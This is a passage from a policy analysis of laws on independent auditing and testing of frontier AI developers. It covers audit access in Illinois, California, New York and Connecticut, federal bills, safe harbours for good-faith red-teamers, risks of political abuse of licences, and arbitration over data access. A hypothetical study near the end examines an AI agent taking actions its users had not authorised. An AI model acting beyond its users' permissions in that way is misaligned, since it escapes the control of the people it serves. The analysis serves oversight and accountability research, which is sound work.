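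The weakest part is the remedy when a company refuses access. The act names no one to settle access disputes between a company and its auditor. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the list of punishable violations includes failing to have an audit performed but not withholding a file. The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the act requires. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. An auditor who complains also risks losing next year's contract, because the company chooses whom to hire.

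The public sees only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the company must publish within 30 days of receiving it. The company may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. State authorities also receive the redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to hold some. However, nothing in the act clearly requires a company to hand one over. The act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's own safety staff and do not mention auditors.

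It is also unclear who can do the audits. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. Kalkar and colleagues partly support the critics, finding that neither criteria nor institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. But OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, which the House passed 110 to 0, so the companies that must find auditors evidently expect to find them. Their support may also reflect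 how much of the process they will control.

### California, New York and Connecticut

California and New York passed their main AI safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, before Illinois did. Neither law gives outside testers access. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and both protect employees who report dangers. The Illinois audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The two laws still help outside testers a little, because testers can compare a company's conduct with the commitments in its published framework.

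In September 2026 California added two laws about the testers themselves. One of them, SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise, manage conflicts of interest and be free of control by the companies they assess. But the law expressly does not require any company to hire a designated organization, and it gives these organizations no right to information, so an AI company will be able to refuse access even to a tester the state has designated.

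Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a reason to cooperate. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft would have let courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. The change protects people harmed by a certified system, but it also makes the verifier's approval less valuable to the company, which weakens the verifier's position when it asks for more data.

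The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and members of the public can report misconduct. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sees the two laws as groundwork for later audit duties (MLex, 2026). If California does add such a duty, only registered auditors will be able to carry it out.

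Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets up a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and companies take part voluntarily. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own measures of success, according to the General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026). This lets verifiers try different methods, but a company could choose the verifier whose definition is easiest to meet. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so a lack of money could keep it small even if legislators never vote to end it.

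### The bills in Congress

Two federal proposals would make audits more frequent. Under the draft Great American AI Act, verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would audit developers twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the same department. A leading company now releases a model about every two months, so at that pace it would release three between assessments and six between the yearly audits in Illinois.

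The Great American AI Act would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct. No state law described above does this. Lawsuits are a serious threat because an AI company can afford years of litigation and most testers cannot. But the immunity would depend on the licence, so a verifier who lost the licence would also lose protection for later work.

Anthropic has circulated a third text, a draft bill under which, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Illinois law uses similar figures but covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and a danger can be foreseeable for years before it is imminent. Evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise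 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That would leave the government with one fewer way to punish a tester. The same article reports that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

Congress has passed none of these proposals, and all three could change.

### Safe harbour for uninvited testers

Many testers choose to work without a contract. They buy an ordinary account, try to make a model misbehave and publish what they find. Companies' terms of use often forbid such attempts, so testers risk losing their accounts. They may also face claims under laws against unauthorised access to computers, or under the American copyright rule against getting round technical locks. A safe harbour would remove these risks for testers who act in good faith.

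In 2024, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. The promise not to close accounts matters at least as much, because closing an account ends a study at once and costs the company nothing. A company could keep that promise by letting independent reviewers, such as a university panel, approve testers in advance or hear their appeals.

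Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create "targeted safe harbors" for research and auditing, on condition that the testers follow established good practice. They add that a safe harbour should not leave a gap in liability. It should not protect someone who steals customers' conversations and calls it research, or excuse a company from liability for a fault that a tester overlooked.

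American law offers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. But a later administration can withdraw that policy, and it does not stop companies from suing. It is also unclear whether a study of racial bias, for example, counts as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the trustworthiness of generative AI from the ban on bypassing technical locks. Its main reason was that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of accounts rather than from that ban.

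The EU's code of practice contains the most detailed promise so far. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses. That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise binds only signatories, and Meta refused to sign the code.

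Even a complete safe harbour would not give outside testers a right of access. It would let them keep querying released models, but the developer would still decide who sees the logs.

### A licence as a political lever

A state that decides who may test AI systems can also exclude testers whose findings it dislikes. Suppose a licensed verifier reports that the ministry's system for recommending training courses, from the invented institute example, steers women away from technical jobs. Officials who cannot refute the report could open an inquiry into the verifier's competence.

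The harm such an inquiry can do depends on what the verifier needs the licence for. Illinois requires no licence, so the state has nothing to withdraw. Under California's SB 813, a verifier that loses its designation loses a mark of quality but can still work. Removal from the AB 1405 register is far more serious, because an unregistered auditor may not sell or carry out a covered audit. The federal bills would go further in one respect by tying the licence to a compulsory national audit, so most of a verifier's income might depend on the licence.

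The grounds for withdrawal also differ. California's agency must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and security lapses, which are fairly easy to prove or disprove. But it must also consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the verifier, and an official could apply those words to almost any controversial report. SB 813 requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess but does not mention independence from the government. It lets the agency set the withdrawal procedure and does not itself guarantee a hearing or an appeal.

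A bill in Ohio would let the state's Attorney General, an elected politician, revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. That is sensible in principle, but AI testing methods become outdated so fast that a hostile Attorney General could usually find one to justify revoking a licence.

Federal licensing carries the most obvious danger. In 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre could not protect its director or its own reports from the administration, so it would be poorly placed to protect verifiers' licences. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI. As long as several states and the federal government can each approve verifiers, no single government can silence a tester nationwide, but a single national licence would remove that safeguard.

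These are predictions, since none of the state schemes has begun to approve verifiers and there is no record of abuse to study. Doing without licences also has drawbacks. Where companies can choose their auditors freely, as in Illinois, they can choose lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Nobody can then disqualify an auditor who approves everything.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest placing the licensing body outside government to protect it from political shifts and budget restrictions. They point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers, periodic reassessment and formal appeals. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the US accounting oversight board, but that board's budget cut and change of members in January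 2026 show that non-profit status alone is not enough to protect a body from political pressure.

The details of the licence may therefore matter more than the legal form of the body that grants it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body review a sample of each verifier's work, chosen partly at random, and respond in stages. It would set a deadline for correcting small faults, require a new analysis at the verifier's expense if conclusions were unsupported, and pause new work and review the licence after serious or repeated failures. An official who wanted to remove a critic would first have to document several failures. Random selection also makes it harder to examine only the verifiers who have caused embarrassment, though the body could still act on complaints from an angry company or ministry.

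They would also license verifiers only for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on classroom tutoring software could not certify defences against cyberattacks. This protects quality, but a government could also use it to exclude a critic by refusing to extend their licence to policing or defence. Drafters can limit this risk by requiring written reasons for every refusal and withdrawal, and by allowing appeals against both.

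### Binding arbitration over access

A right to information also needs someone to enforce it quickly. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, a verifier would list the evidence it needs before testing starts, and the licensing body would check that the list is proportionate. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, a neutral arbitrator would make a final, legally binding decision. The verifier would record in its report what it could not see and how that limited its conclusions.

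Arbitration has practical advantages over going to court, because an arbitrator can know the technology, examine trade secrets in private and decide within weeks. It would also supply what Illinois lacks, and would be more impartial than the AI Act, under which the European Commission both makes the demand and judges the reply.

The plan has a weakness because the licensing body checks the list first. A politically cautious official could strike out the most revealing item as disproportionate, and the company would never have to object. The verifier should be able to take that decision to the arbitrator as well. If a minister appoints the arbitrators, the government gains a second means of pressure. A statute could instead create a standing list of arbitrators, with courts, testers and companies each naming a third of the members and one drawn by lot for each case.

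Making access decisions final prevents a company from appealing for years, but it also leaves a tester unable to challenge a bad decision. Allowing court appeals only for bias or a clear breach of the statute would be a reasonable compromise if the company had to hand over the data in the meantime. Because disclosure can't be undone, the tester would need to follow strict confidentiality rules until the court ruled.

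Arbitration over access does not protect the verifier's licence, because a government that loses could still open an inquiry into the verifier. Drafters could send licence disputes to the same independent panel and let the verifier keep its licence until the panel decides.

### One request for six months of logs

Suppose a team of university researchers (invented, like the institute) asks an AI company on 3 July 2028 for the logs of its public AI agent from January to June. The team wants to know how often the agent took actions that users had not authorised. The company, which has revenue of several billion dollars and operates in the EU and all the states discussed here, refuses. The table assumes the laws have not changed by then.

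| Law | What the team can do | Where the request stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Apply to the coordinator as vetted researchers | At once, if the Commission has not designated the service; otherwise the coordinator can order access |
| EU AI Act | Send its concerns to the scientific panel | At the Commission, which can demand the logs but need not do so or share them with the team |
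| Illinois SB 315 | Read the redacted audit report | At the company's choice of auditor, who can see the logs only if the audit needs them |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apply for designation or registration | At the company, which need not hire any verifier |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Compare published frameworks and reports with the agent's behaviour | Before it starts, since neither law provides for such a request |
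| Connecticut HB 5222 | Apply to be one of the five verifiers | At the company, which takes part only if it wants to |
| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER AI Act, if passed | Seek a federal licence | At the licensing authority, or when the work goes to another verifier |

The first row is the only one in which the team itself could get the logs. The team's request must be proportionate, so it should not ask for every conversation. If one session in 1,000 contains an unauthorised action, a random sample of 3,000 sessions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such session. The team would have to specify how to draw the sample, because a company that picked the sessions could leave out the worst. The coordinator could require the company to remove names and let the team work in a secure environment.

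Even then the procedure is slow. Ignoring public holidays, the coordinator's 80 working days end on 23 October. If the company takes its full 15 days to object and the coordinator takes another 15 to reject the objection, the team gets its answer on 22 November, 142 days after it applied. It would still have to wait for the company to deliver the data. By then, a company that releases a model every two months would have replaced the model in the logs twice.
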